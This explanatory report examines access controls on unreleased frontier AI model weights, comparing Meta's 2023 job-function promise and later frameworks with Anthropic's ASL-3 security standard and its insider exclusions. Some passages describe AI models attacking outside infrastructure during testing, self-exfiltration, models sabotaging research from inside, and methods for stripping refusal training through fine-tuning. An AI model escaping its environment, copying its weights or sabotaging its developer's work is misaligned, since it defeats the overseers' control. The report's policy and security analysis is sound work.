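# Access controls on unreleased frontier model weights

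## What model weights are and why developers restrict them before release

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of numbers called weights. They set how strongly each unit of a neural network acts on the next, and together they determine what the model returns for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the involvement of the company that made it. Developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) therefore limit who may hold, change or run the weights. In 2023 several of them, including Meta, promised to restrict access to people whose jobs require it. Such limits apply to a company's staff, to outsiders such as testers and business partners, and to AI agents (models that use software tools with little human supervision).

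### The versions that exist before release

Training software sets a model's weights by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but has not been trained when to refuse requests. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further by training on selected examples and rewarding desirable outputs. Developers can use this stage to train the model to refuse requests such as one for a nerve agent recipe, producing a safety-trained version.

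During training, the developer saves copies of the weights. Each copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot, is a model that someone could run. Anthropic explains in the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (a safety and capability report that accompanies the model) that it generally evaluates several snapshots during training. It then judges the risk from the release candidate and from the trend leading up to it. An unreleased model therefore has many sets of weights. A rule that protected only the final set would leave out late checkpoints that may be nearly as capable and have had less safety training.

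Developers also make versions that do not refuse at all. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) defines these "helpful-only" models as ones trained without safety constraints, and reports that leading AI companies use them widely as internal tools for red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. Testers need these versions because a model's refusal to answer a virology question does not show whether it could answer. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests of Opus 5 on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. A helpful-only checkpoint is probably the worst one to have stolen, since the thief would have no refusals to remove.

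Some safeguards are outside the weights. A filter, for example, can be a separate program that inspects the model's inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted. Someone who copies the weights gets any refusal training they contain, but not the filters that run as separate programs.

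### Four kinds of access

"Access to a model" can mean at least four things. Copying means reading the complete weights and writing them somewhere else. Changing means altering the weights, usually by further training. Running means having the model compute on machines one controls. Querying means sending inputs and receiving outputs through an interface, such as a chat application or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). Weight access is the ability to read, copy or change the weights, and query access is the ability to query the model without reading them.

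Someone who can copy a model's weights can also do everything else with the model, given enough hardware, but being able to use or modify a model doesn't necessarily allow someone to copy its weights. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune through an API, which means giving it a short further round of training on chosen examples. The customer supplies the examples, but OpenAI's systems do the training and OpenAI keeps the altered weights.

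A developer might employ a biologist to test whether an unreleased model gives useful advice on growing a virus. She types a question into an internal web page, which sends it to a server in a data center. The server holds the weights in memory, computes an answer and returns it as text. Her account can call that server but can't open the storage that holds the weight files, and the server has no command that would send them to her. After thousands of questions she may know the model's behavior very well, but she still couldn't run it at home because she has no copy of the weights.

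Suppose an employee needs a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. A colleague starts a fine-tuning job by naming a checkpoint and a set of examples. A program with its own permissions loads the weights, adjusts them and stores a new checkpoint, so the colleague changes the model without reading the weights. Of the people involved, perhaps only the engineer who repairs the loading program ever needs to read the files directly.

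The example is invented, but the division is realistic. RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts for its study *Securing AI Model Weights* and concluded that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, so developers can put copy-resistant interfaces between users and the weights. OpenAI described one such separation to Reuters, saying that the large code repository open to much of its staff does not contain the model weights (Reuters story carried by NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026).

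Query access also carries risk because it allows distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The developer needs another model to start from, and the result is an imitation rather than a copy, but limits on weight access do not prevent distillation.

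### Two meanings of "unreleased"

The 2023 promise concerned "proprietary and unreleased" weights, a phrase quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). "Unreleased" fits two different situations.

Model weights can be unreleased in two situations. In the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. The company may still be training or testing it, or may be holding it back. Business Today's *Stop training new models* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Axios, mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. In the second, the company sells access to the model but keeps the weights private, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 5.

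The term "unreleased" has no settled meaning, which affects what developers' promises cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts API-only availability as a form of "model release", so by its definition Opus 5 is a released model with closed weights. A developer using that definition could treat a promise to protect unreleased models as expiring at launch, although a theft the day after launch would do as much damage as one the day before. The more protective definition treats weights as unreleased until the developer publishes them for anyone to download. European guidance is similar. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act aims to prevent unauthorized copying until a model is either publicly released or securely deleted.

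Launching a model changes the security problem. Before launch, a company can keep the model on a few isolated machines if it accepts the inconvenience. A commercial model has to be available online around the clock, and RAND points out that this limits how far a developer can isolate it. However, developers have usually finished testing a model by the time they launch it.

### Why developers restrict the weights

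A developer cannot recall copies of model weights once they are outside its control. Hosting sites can take files down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people will still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair a fault in those copies, whereas a fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once. RAND treats the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model as irreversible for this reason. Leaks are distinct from thefts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

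The holder of a copy can also train the safeguards out of it. Refusal is a pattern in the weights, and further training on examples of compliance overwrites it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged. Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred examples to remove a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on innocent data weakened it. These models are old by now, but people also remove refusals from newer ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under "abliterated", the word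 for a model whose refusals someone has removed.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that this is a poor argument for restricting weights, because the same attack works on closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. Researchers have carried it out on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API. The objection is correct, so keeping weights private does not by itself protect a model's safeguards. But a developer that runs the fine-tuning service can inspect the examples, reject the job and shut down the altered model. It can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's machine, where, according to the MAIAM survey, removing the safeguards is also far cheaper.

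Developers can make such retraining harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than defenses added in post-training did. This result comes from only one area of knowledge. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) was more pessimistic about resistance techniques in general, reporting that researchers had reversed them with fewer than 100 examples.

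Weights are also expensive to produce. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever steals the weights benefits from all of that spending, as well as from the training data and the developer's unpublished improvements in method. To use the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which the thief might infer from the weights themselves, and computing power to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the price of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under seven dollars per million words (four tokens make about three words). Theft also matters to governments. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with stolen weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

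Model weights are a sensible thing to guard because they are so large. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces in network traffic. The architecture is harder to protect because many researchers need to know it to do their work, and an engineer can memorize it.

Developers also restrict weights before launch because they may not yet know what the model can do. Tests for dangerous capabilities run during and after training, so if a checkpoint leaks partway through, its risks have not been fully measured. According to an Axios report relayed by Business Today and based largely on unnamed sources, the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than their public ones, and Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically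 make it safe. Restricting the weights does little about harm that a model causes while the company's own staff are using it.

### Whom the limits guard against

Outside attackers range from amateurs to the intelligence services of large states, and RAND's five security levels follow that range. In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) reported expert estimates that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 percent chance.

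Insiders are people with legitimate access who could misuse it. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI documents on behalf of China, and in October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Neither case involved weights, as NDTV's story describes them, but they show that employees may act for someone else.

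AI agents are the newest concern. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. The models did not target OpenAI's own weights, but an agent that breaks out of its test environment could look for weights too. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to guard against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems.

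These dangers overlap in practice. Also in July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to help them break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems including the main code repository. An outsider with a stolen account can do whatever its owner could do, so the harm depends on how much access the owner had.

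The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The biologist would get query access to one checkpoint until her test ends. An agent running the same test would get its own account with the same narrow permission, rather than inheriting all the permissions of the employee who started it. By contrast, people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone who could open the code in the company's repository could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

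RAND's 2024 advice applies the principle of least privilege to weights: developers should keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, authorize fewer people to access them, and harden the interfaces through which everyone else works. RAND found none of these measures in wide use but thought all of them feasible within a year. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), Gupta reports the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, that adequate protection would require major changes, including limits on employee access. Gupta notes that such steps could slow model development. A developer that promises only to grant access by job function commits to less than least privilege, because the promise doesn't specify which checkpoints people may reach, whether they may copy the weights or only query the model, or when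 their permission ends.

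## Meta's commitment and how its wording has changed

Meta made the job-function promise in its own name in October 2023, in a statement for the British government, which had asked about the company's policies while preparing an international summit on AI safety. In the section on security controls, Meta (2023) said it already secured its computing environments according to the sensitivity of each project, from open research on public data to proprietary models in consumer products. It also said it actively managed and physically protected these environments and ran insider threat detection programs to match the level of risk. It then made the promise, which applied to the unreleased weights of frontier systems and had four parts.

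### The four parts of the promise

Meta committed to treating the weights as "core intellectual property", especially with hackers and insiders in mind. This standard is relative, because it calls for the same care as the company's most valuable secrets, and companies differ in how well they protect those. The wording also ties protection to commercial value, which is a poor guide to danger. A helpful-only checkpoint, for example, has little commercial value because Meta is unlikely to sell it, but it would be dangerous if stolen.

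Under the job-function rule, only people whose job function requires access to the weights get it. Because the rule ties permission to a role, it gives no reason to withdraw access between uses, even for an engineer who maintains the software that loads checkpoints and may need the weights only twice a month.

Meta also promised a "robust insider threat detection program." This covers people allowed access under the job-function rule, since someone who needs the weights for work can still copy them for another purpose. Here too, Meta defined the standard by comparison with how it protects its most valuable trade secrets.

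Finally, Meta promised that its staff would handle the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", to make an "unapproved release" less likely. That wording leaves Meta free to approve a release at any time. This freedom mattered to Meta, which had launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). If Meta plans to publish a model's weights, the promise covers only the months before anyone can download them.

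Meta attached no deadline to any of the four parts, listed no specific measures and did not offer to report on its progress.

### How much of the wording is Meta's own

In July 2023, Meta and six other AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments negotiated with the US government. The third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerns model weights, and Meta's later statement follows it almost phrase by phrase.

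| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Meta, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "models in scope" | "frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments" |
| Status of the weights | "core intellectual property for their business" | "core intellectual property for our business" |
| People with access | "those whose job function requires it" | "those whose job function requires" |
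| Insider threats | "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | "will have in place a robust insider threat detection program" |
| Secure environment | "storing and working with the weights" | "work with the weights" |
| Danger to avoid | "unsanctioned release" | "unapproved release" |

Meta left out "storing", and the other differences are only grammar and synonyms. The omission could matter because a thief is at least as likely to copy weights from storage as from a machine that is running them. But Meta probably did not mean to exempt stored weights, since it introduced the passage by citing the third commitment and had already signed the version that includes storage.

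Other signatories used the same words. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the whole list and credits the White House with it. The job-function rule is therefore wording that seven companies could accept, and it shows little about how Meta in particular organizes access. Meta says the commitments drew on input from leading AI companies and reflected things it had been building into its products for years. If so, the promise may have described what Meta already did and required no change.

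### Hard cases

Neither Meta nor the White House named anyone to decide what a job requires, so the decision stays with the company. For example, a researcher who studies how a model represents false statements internally could work through an interface that returns the internal readings she requests, but she could work faster with the full weights on her own machine. She would be denied the weights if "requires" means that the work is impossible without them, but she and many of her colleagues would get them if inconvenience is enough. RAND found that most uses of weights don't need full read access, which suggests that fairly few people would qualify under the stricter reading.

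The rule does not distinguish employees from anyone else. Meta had employees, contract workers and outside vendors attack Llama 2 before its release, although that work needs only query access. A contractor or a cloud company's administrator whose job did require the weights would qualify for access under the rule. The insider threat program would then have to cover people on another company's payroll, and Meta did not say that it does. AI agents fit the rule even less well because they have no job function. In their first commitment in 2023, the companies promised to test whether models could copy themselves, but they wrote no access rule about that ability.

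The promise concerns "model weights", so on any natural reading it doesn't cover query access. Meta could let its entire staff chat with an unreleased model without breaking the promise. Fine-tuning through an internal service is harder to classify, because the employee who starts the job changes the weights without reading them. A cautious company would count this as weight access, though the wording doesn't require it.

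The largest uncertainty is which models the promise covers. The White House text applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is covered. If it means the frontier at any given time, a model is covered only while it outperforms every released model, so a developer in second place has no obligation.

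Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, compares Muse Spark, the company's 2026 flagship and the model behind its Meta AI assistant, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It describes Muse Spark as competitive on most of the report's measures but well behind on hacking tasks that a model carries out by itself. Muse Spark solved 65 percent of the Cybench challenges, while Anthropic had reported 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set. Muse Spark is therefore not clearly "overall more powerful" than its rivals, so under a moving frontier the job-function rule may never have applied to it.

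Eight more companies joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and they accepted a definition without this gap. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same clause on weights but compares each model with the best one the same company has produced. Muse Spark would have met that test, since Meta expected it to outperform the company's earlier models. But Meta's definition comes from the commitments it signed in July.

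Even the September definition leaves out early training. A developer learns how powerful a model is by training and testing it, and an early checkpoint of a model that will later lead the field is weaker than models already on sale. Someone who steals that checkpoint can continue the training. To keep the promise in substance, a developer has to protect a model based on how powerful it expects the model to become.

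It is also unclear when the commitment ends, because that depends on what "unreleased" means. Meta's later documents use "closed release" for putting a model into its products without publishing the weights, so in Meta's terms Muse Spark has been released. The commitment makes more sense if weights count as "unreleased" until Meta publishes them, because it aims to prevent an unapproved release, and the weights are what could get out without approval.

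On that reading, the promise ends separately for each set of weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that in August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer and said that Muse Spark 1.2 would also get an open-weight version. Once people can download that version, restricting staff access to the same weights has no point. The base model, the other checkpoints and any helpful-only version of Muse Spark 1.2 would still be unreleased. So would its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, which Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) describes as a priced product, unless Meta publishes those weights too.

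### From groups of people to protocols

Meta issued its next public rules on access, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of promises it had signed in May 2024. The framework assigns each model a risk level based on how much it would help someone carry out one of several "threat scenarios", such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. The risk level determines which security measures apply and what happens to the model.

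Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, is version 2 of the same document. It keeps the three levels but changes most of their consequences.

| Risk level | Access in 2025 | Consequence in 2025 | Access in 2026 | Consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | "a small number of experts" | Stop development | "protocols for heightened access controls", overseen by one or both of two senior officers | Develop with mitigations |
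| High | "a core research team" | Do not release | "protocols for heightened access controls", plus security protections | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | Depends on release strategy | Release | Depends on deployment strategy | Deploy |

The 2025 limits went further than the job-function rule by tying access to how dangerous the model was, so someone whose job required the weights could still lose access if they were outside the core team. The 2025 limits may also have covered more kinds of access. Meta limited "access" that year without saying to what, which could include sending the model questions, while version 2 refers only to access to model weights. However, Meta never put a number on "core" or "small", and the 2025 limits started only at high risk, while the 2023 promise has no such threshold within its scope. The two rules could therefore operate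 together, with the job-function rule as the minimum for every frontier model and the tighter limits for dangerous ones.

The consequences have changed less than they appear to in the change log. In 2025, Meta said it would halt development of a critical-risk model if it could not reduce the risk, and would keep looking for ways to do so. Under version 2, it will continue development only after putting safeguards in place and validating that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta explains that strict limits on weight access are incompatible with active development, which needs a wider team. The default has moved from stopping to continuing under conditions, but both versions allow Meta to proceed once it judges the risk acceptable.

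Meta also widened the critical category. In 2025, a model reached it only by "uniquely" enabling a threat scenario. Under version 2, a model reaches it if further development could "substantially contribute" to one, meaning that the model would be a material factor. The risks now include loss of control over AI systems, as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. More models could therefore trigger heightened access controls at the critical level. The high level changed less because Meta had already defined it in 2025 by "significant uplift", a similar test.

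The qualification "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" now covers more of Meta's commitment at critical risk. In 2025 it applied to the protections against hacking and theft, but not to the limit on access to a small number of experts. In version 2 the access controls are the protection, and the phrase qualifies what they should achieve. Meta can therefore weigh commercial cost against tighter access to its most dangerous models. Neither version uses the phrase at high risk, so the wording is weaker at critical risk, the more dangerous level.

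### The baseline and the five kinds of deployment

Below high risk, version 2 gives a general assurance about the frontier models that Meta releases under the framework. It says that Meta maintains processes to ensure that the security of their weights meets "a baseline of controls" against theft and tampering by internal and external attackers. It does not list the controls or tie them to an outside scale such as RAND's security levels. For the development period, Meta writes only that strong weight security is "important" when a model may enable a catastrophe, without committing to provide it.

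The baseline does at least cover a clearer set of models than the 2023 promise, and it no longer excludes a model because another company has a more capable one. Meta now counts a model as frontier if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also counts a model that matches one Meta has already found dangerous, or whose training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

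Version 2 also defines five kinds of deployment, while the 2025 text mentioned three. Internal deployment makes a model available only to Meta personnel. Limited deployment gives a final version to a small set of vetted outsiders, and controlled deployment gives a model to a small percentage of product users before the rest. In a closed release, Meta puts the model into its products but keeps the weights to itself, and in an open release it publishes them.

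These definitions describe who may use a model but mostly don't specify who may have a copy of its weights. Vetted outsiders in a limited deployment might receive a copy or only an account on Meta's servers, and Meta could revoke the account but not the copy. "Meta personnel" is also imprecise, since it could mean the team that built the model or the whole workforce, with or without contractors.

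### A looser promise or a fuller system

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls version 2 "significantly updated and more rigorous". There is a good case for that description where responsibility is concerned. In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Now the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and the Chief AI Officer must approve a model before deployment. The board of directors oversees compliance. Meta is also developing a channel through which employees can report breaches of the framework, with the option of anonymity and protection against retaliation. The most important change is that Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with its closed and open frontier releases, including an overview of how it secures the weights against internal and external threats. In 2025 it had promised to keep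 sharing information through model cards and research papers.

A rule about people still has an advantage over these arrangements, because an ordinary employee can tell when the company breaks it. Suppose an engineer on the advertising team finds that she can open the weights of a high-risk model. Under the 2025 framework, she could be fairly sure that something was wrong, because she is not on a core research team. Under version 2, she would have to know what the protocol allows, and Meta has not published it. Her complaint would end up with the internal governance function and the same two officers who run the system. Those officers also have a smaller role in the access rules than one might expect, since Meta assigns them oversight of the access controls only at critical risk.

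Meta promises less in version 2 than in the previous version about who may hold the weights. The old wording also gave little protection, since Meta could have called five hundred people a core research team. Meta has not explained the change. The change log covers the new consequences, risk areas and officers, and refers in general terms to security processes that match the risk level. It does not mention the removal of the references to a core research team and a small number of experts, although Meta undertakes in the same document to justify its modifications.

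### What Meta discloses about Muse Spark

The stronger accountability could make up for the lost limits if the preparedness reports showed how the access controls work. Muse Spark is a good test because its rating should have triggered those controls. Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards. It then added refusals, misuse detection and monitoring, which lowered the remaining deployment risk to "moderate or lower". Under version 2, the rating before safeguards determines the security measures, which is sensible because those safeguards would not constrain someone who had stolen the weights.

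Meta describes five measures for securing its weights, in about one page of a report of more than 150 pages. It keeps a central inventory of weights, tracks where they are throughout their life and searches for unregistered copies. It gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score and applies stricter controls as the score rises. It limits access with read and write controls and "layered defenses". A central team monitors continuously for unauthorized access, tampering and theft, and investigates incidents. Intelligence staff study possible attackers.

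The inventory and the scores are the most informative part. They show that Meta protects checkpoints as well as finished models, and the inventory matters because a company cannot restrict copies it has lost track of. The report gives little information about access itself. Meta says that access is limited, but not to whom, on what grounds, for how long or with whose approval, and it doesn't give the number of people. It doesn't mention the job-function rule. It also doesn't confirm that the high-risk rating led anyone to start the heightened access controls, so a reader cannot tell whether the page describes those controls or Meta's normal practice.

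Meta writes that it developed Muse Spark under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but the framework received that name only on April 7, 2026, three weeks before the date on the report. Most of the development must have taken place while the published framework was still the 2025 version, which limited access to a high-risk model to a core research team. Meta may have been working from a draft of version 2. It does not say whether the 2025 limit ever applied to this model.

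Much of the safety assessment depends on this page. Meta did not test what someone could do by maliciously fine-tuning Muse Spark, because it assumed that users would not have access to the weights. That assumption is reasonable for customers of a closed release, but it does not cover a thief or an insider. The less a company tests for that case, the more its conclusion depends on security that outsiders cannot inspect.

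Meta's later reports still address the topic. The table of contents of the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026) lists a section on security practices, which again fills about a page. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also covers the company's practices for securing model weights.

### Whether the 2023 promise still stands

Meta does not appear to have withdrawn the promise. Its transparency site still carried the full statement in November 2025, nine months after the first framework, with no notice that anything had replaced it. Meta may have regarded the promise as valid alongside the framework, or nobody may have revised the page. Version 2 neither repeats nor cancels the job-function rule, and its change log begins in February 2025.

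In the White House text of the original commitments, the companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations, so a company could argue that European rules on protecting weights already count, although the US government wrote the document with US legislation in view. The commitments did not end by their own terms when the Biden administration left office in January 2025, because their duration depends on regulation.

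So the promise most likely still stands, but it may not cover Meta's own leading model, and it does not appear in the framework that Meta now applies. A job-function rule would naturally belong in the "baseline of controls" that version 2 mentions but does not specify. If Meta still follows the rule, it could confirm that in one sentence of its next preparedness report.

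## What other developers' policies say about access

By December 2025, twelve companies, including Meta, had published policies on severe risks from frontier AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its comparison quotes the main passages of each policy. All of the companies except Naver, from South Korea, promise to protect model weights. The list contains no Chinese developer, though METR may have missed one or one may have published a policy since then.

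In 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon accepted the same job-function wording as Meta. In their own policies, they mostly describe the attackers their security should withstand or the types of control they use, and give less detail about who may hold the weights. Anthropic was the most specific about attackers and also stated which of its employees its security standard did not cover.

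### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, committed the company to introducing a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, was the last version that worked this way.

Under version 2.2, ASL-2 was the default for every model and was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. It called for an insider risk program that tied access to job roles, strict rules on copying weights within company networks, and storage only on approved systems. Anthropic therefore had its own form of the job-function rule, which applied regardless of a model's capabilities.

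A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below these thresholds, it had to treat the model as having crossed them.

Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that attack many targets with known techniques. The standard excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic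 said it excluded them because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous.

To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to model the threats, follow established security frameworks, plan audits and cover any partner's systems that held its models. It expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The policy mentioned "weight access minimization and monitoring" but did not specify the details, because in October 2024 the company had replaced its list of specific safeguards with broader requirements.

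Anthropic described its access controls in a separate, non-binding plan, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, nobody has permanent high-level access to the weights. An employee who needs access gives a reason, confirms the request on a hardware device and gets approval from another employee, and then receives temporary access with only the permissions they need. Researchers otherwise work through tools that don't expose the weights. This is much closer to least privilege than tying access to job roles, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that many of the plan's security measures were already in place. But Anthropic could drop the plan without breaking its policy.

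Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 at once, its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a faster substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights and pause the training of any model that matched or exceeded the one it could not protect. No other developer's text in METR's comparison includes deletion. The one exception was that Anthropic might lower the requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

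### The employees outside the standard

Anthropic's list of attackers included "internal employees", whom a footnote divided into "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders. Basic insiders had neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insiders had permanent access or could request temporary access. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but not against sophisticated ones or any insider working for a state.

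The terms "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading because they describe a person's permissions, not their skill. An engineer who repaired the software that loads checkpoints was a sophisticated insider even if she knew nothing about evading security, while a talented hacker in the payroll department was a basic insider.

A job-function rule divides employees roughly as the ASL-3 standard did. It keeps out people whose work doesn't require the weights, who are mostly basic insiders, and admits people whose work does, who are all sophisticated insiders. The ASL-3 standard did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, so a company that followed both perfectly would have two layers of protection against basic insiders but would have made no claim to stop the employees it admits.

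Anthropic still planned to supervise the engineer's access to the weights. Under its 2024 plan, she would have had to give a reason and get approval, and the company would have monitored access and set out fake weights as a trap. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would be enough to stop her. The standard still covered a criminal who stole her password, because that attacker would be an outsider. It is less clear whether the standard covered a rival company bribing her, because corporate espionage teams were in scope but she was not.

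The excluded group could also include people who never handle the weights. A server that answers questions uses the weights too, so a researcher with an account on that server might count as a sophisticated insider even if she couldn't read the weight files. Anyone who could request temporary access counted, even if they never had. Replacing standing access with time-limited access gives people fewer opportunities to steal the weights, but it didn't shrink the excluded group. The footnote didn't specify whether "insider" included the staff of cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, and critics and Anthropic staff have since disagreed about this.

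Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a small group. That month, it extended the exclusion to everyone with access to the relevant systems and called this a minor revision. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, in the same month.

Anthropic gave three reasons. For weapons, it was concerned about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than stolen weights were. It also argued that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, too few to affect the risk significantly. For models that automate research, it was mainly concerned that the models might sabotage the company's work from within, which doesn't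 require stolen weights.

The first argument is plausible as a claim about likelihood, but a theft could be much less likely than a jailbreak and still matter. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, and version 2.2 required it to do so promptly, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

The second argument depends on numbers that Anthropic did not publish with it. If "systems that process model weights" is read broadly, the group may not have been small, and it may have grown with the company. The third argument is stronger, because a model that sabotages research from inside is equally dangerous whether or not its weights leave the company. But a model that can do a researcher's job would be valuable to a competitor, so theft remains a concern for reasons the argument doesn't address.

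### What Anthropic kept in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and has amended it several times since. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, the company says that one cautious developer cannot make the world safe if others carry on without strong safeguards. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

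Anthropic kept ASL-3 and promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It may change particular measures as long as the replacements are at least as robust. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) repeats this commitment but adds that it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

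Version 3.4 no longer lists the attackers in scope or defines types of insider. The May 2025 exclusion appears only in an old changelog entry. It presumably still applies to the ASL-3 protections Anthropic is maintaining, since nothing in the new policy extends them to employees with access. Anthropic also no longer lists controls for future safety levels, an approach it found too rigid. It prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should address.

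Anthropic's recommendations for the industry do address employees with access, but at a much higher threshold. When AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not use it to do significantly more catastrophic harm. It expects this to require internal usage rules and controls for everyone, including the chief executive. It also recommends protection against theft at roughly RAND's SL4, which RAND defines by the standard operations of the most capable state attackers. Anthropic thus acknowledges that trusted employees could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not commit to following its own recommendation for addressing that risk.

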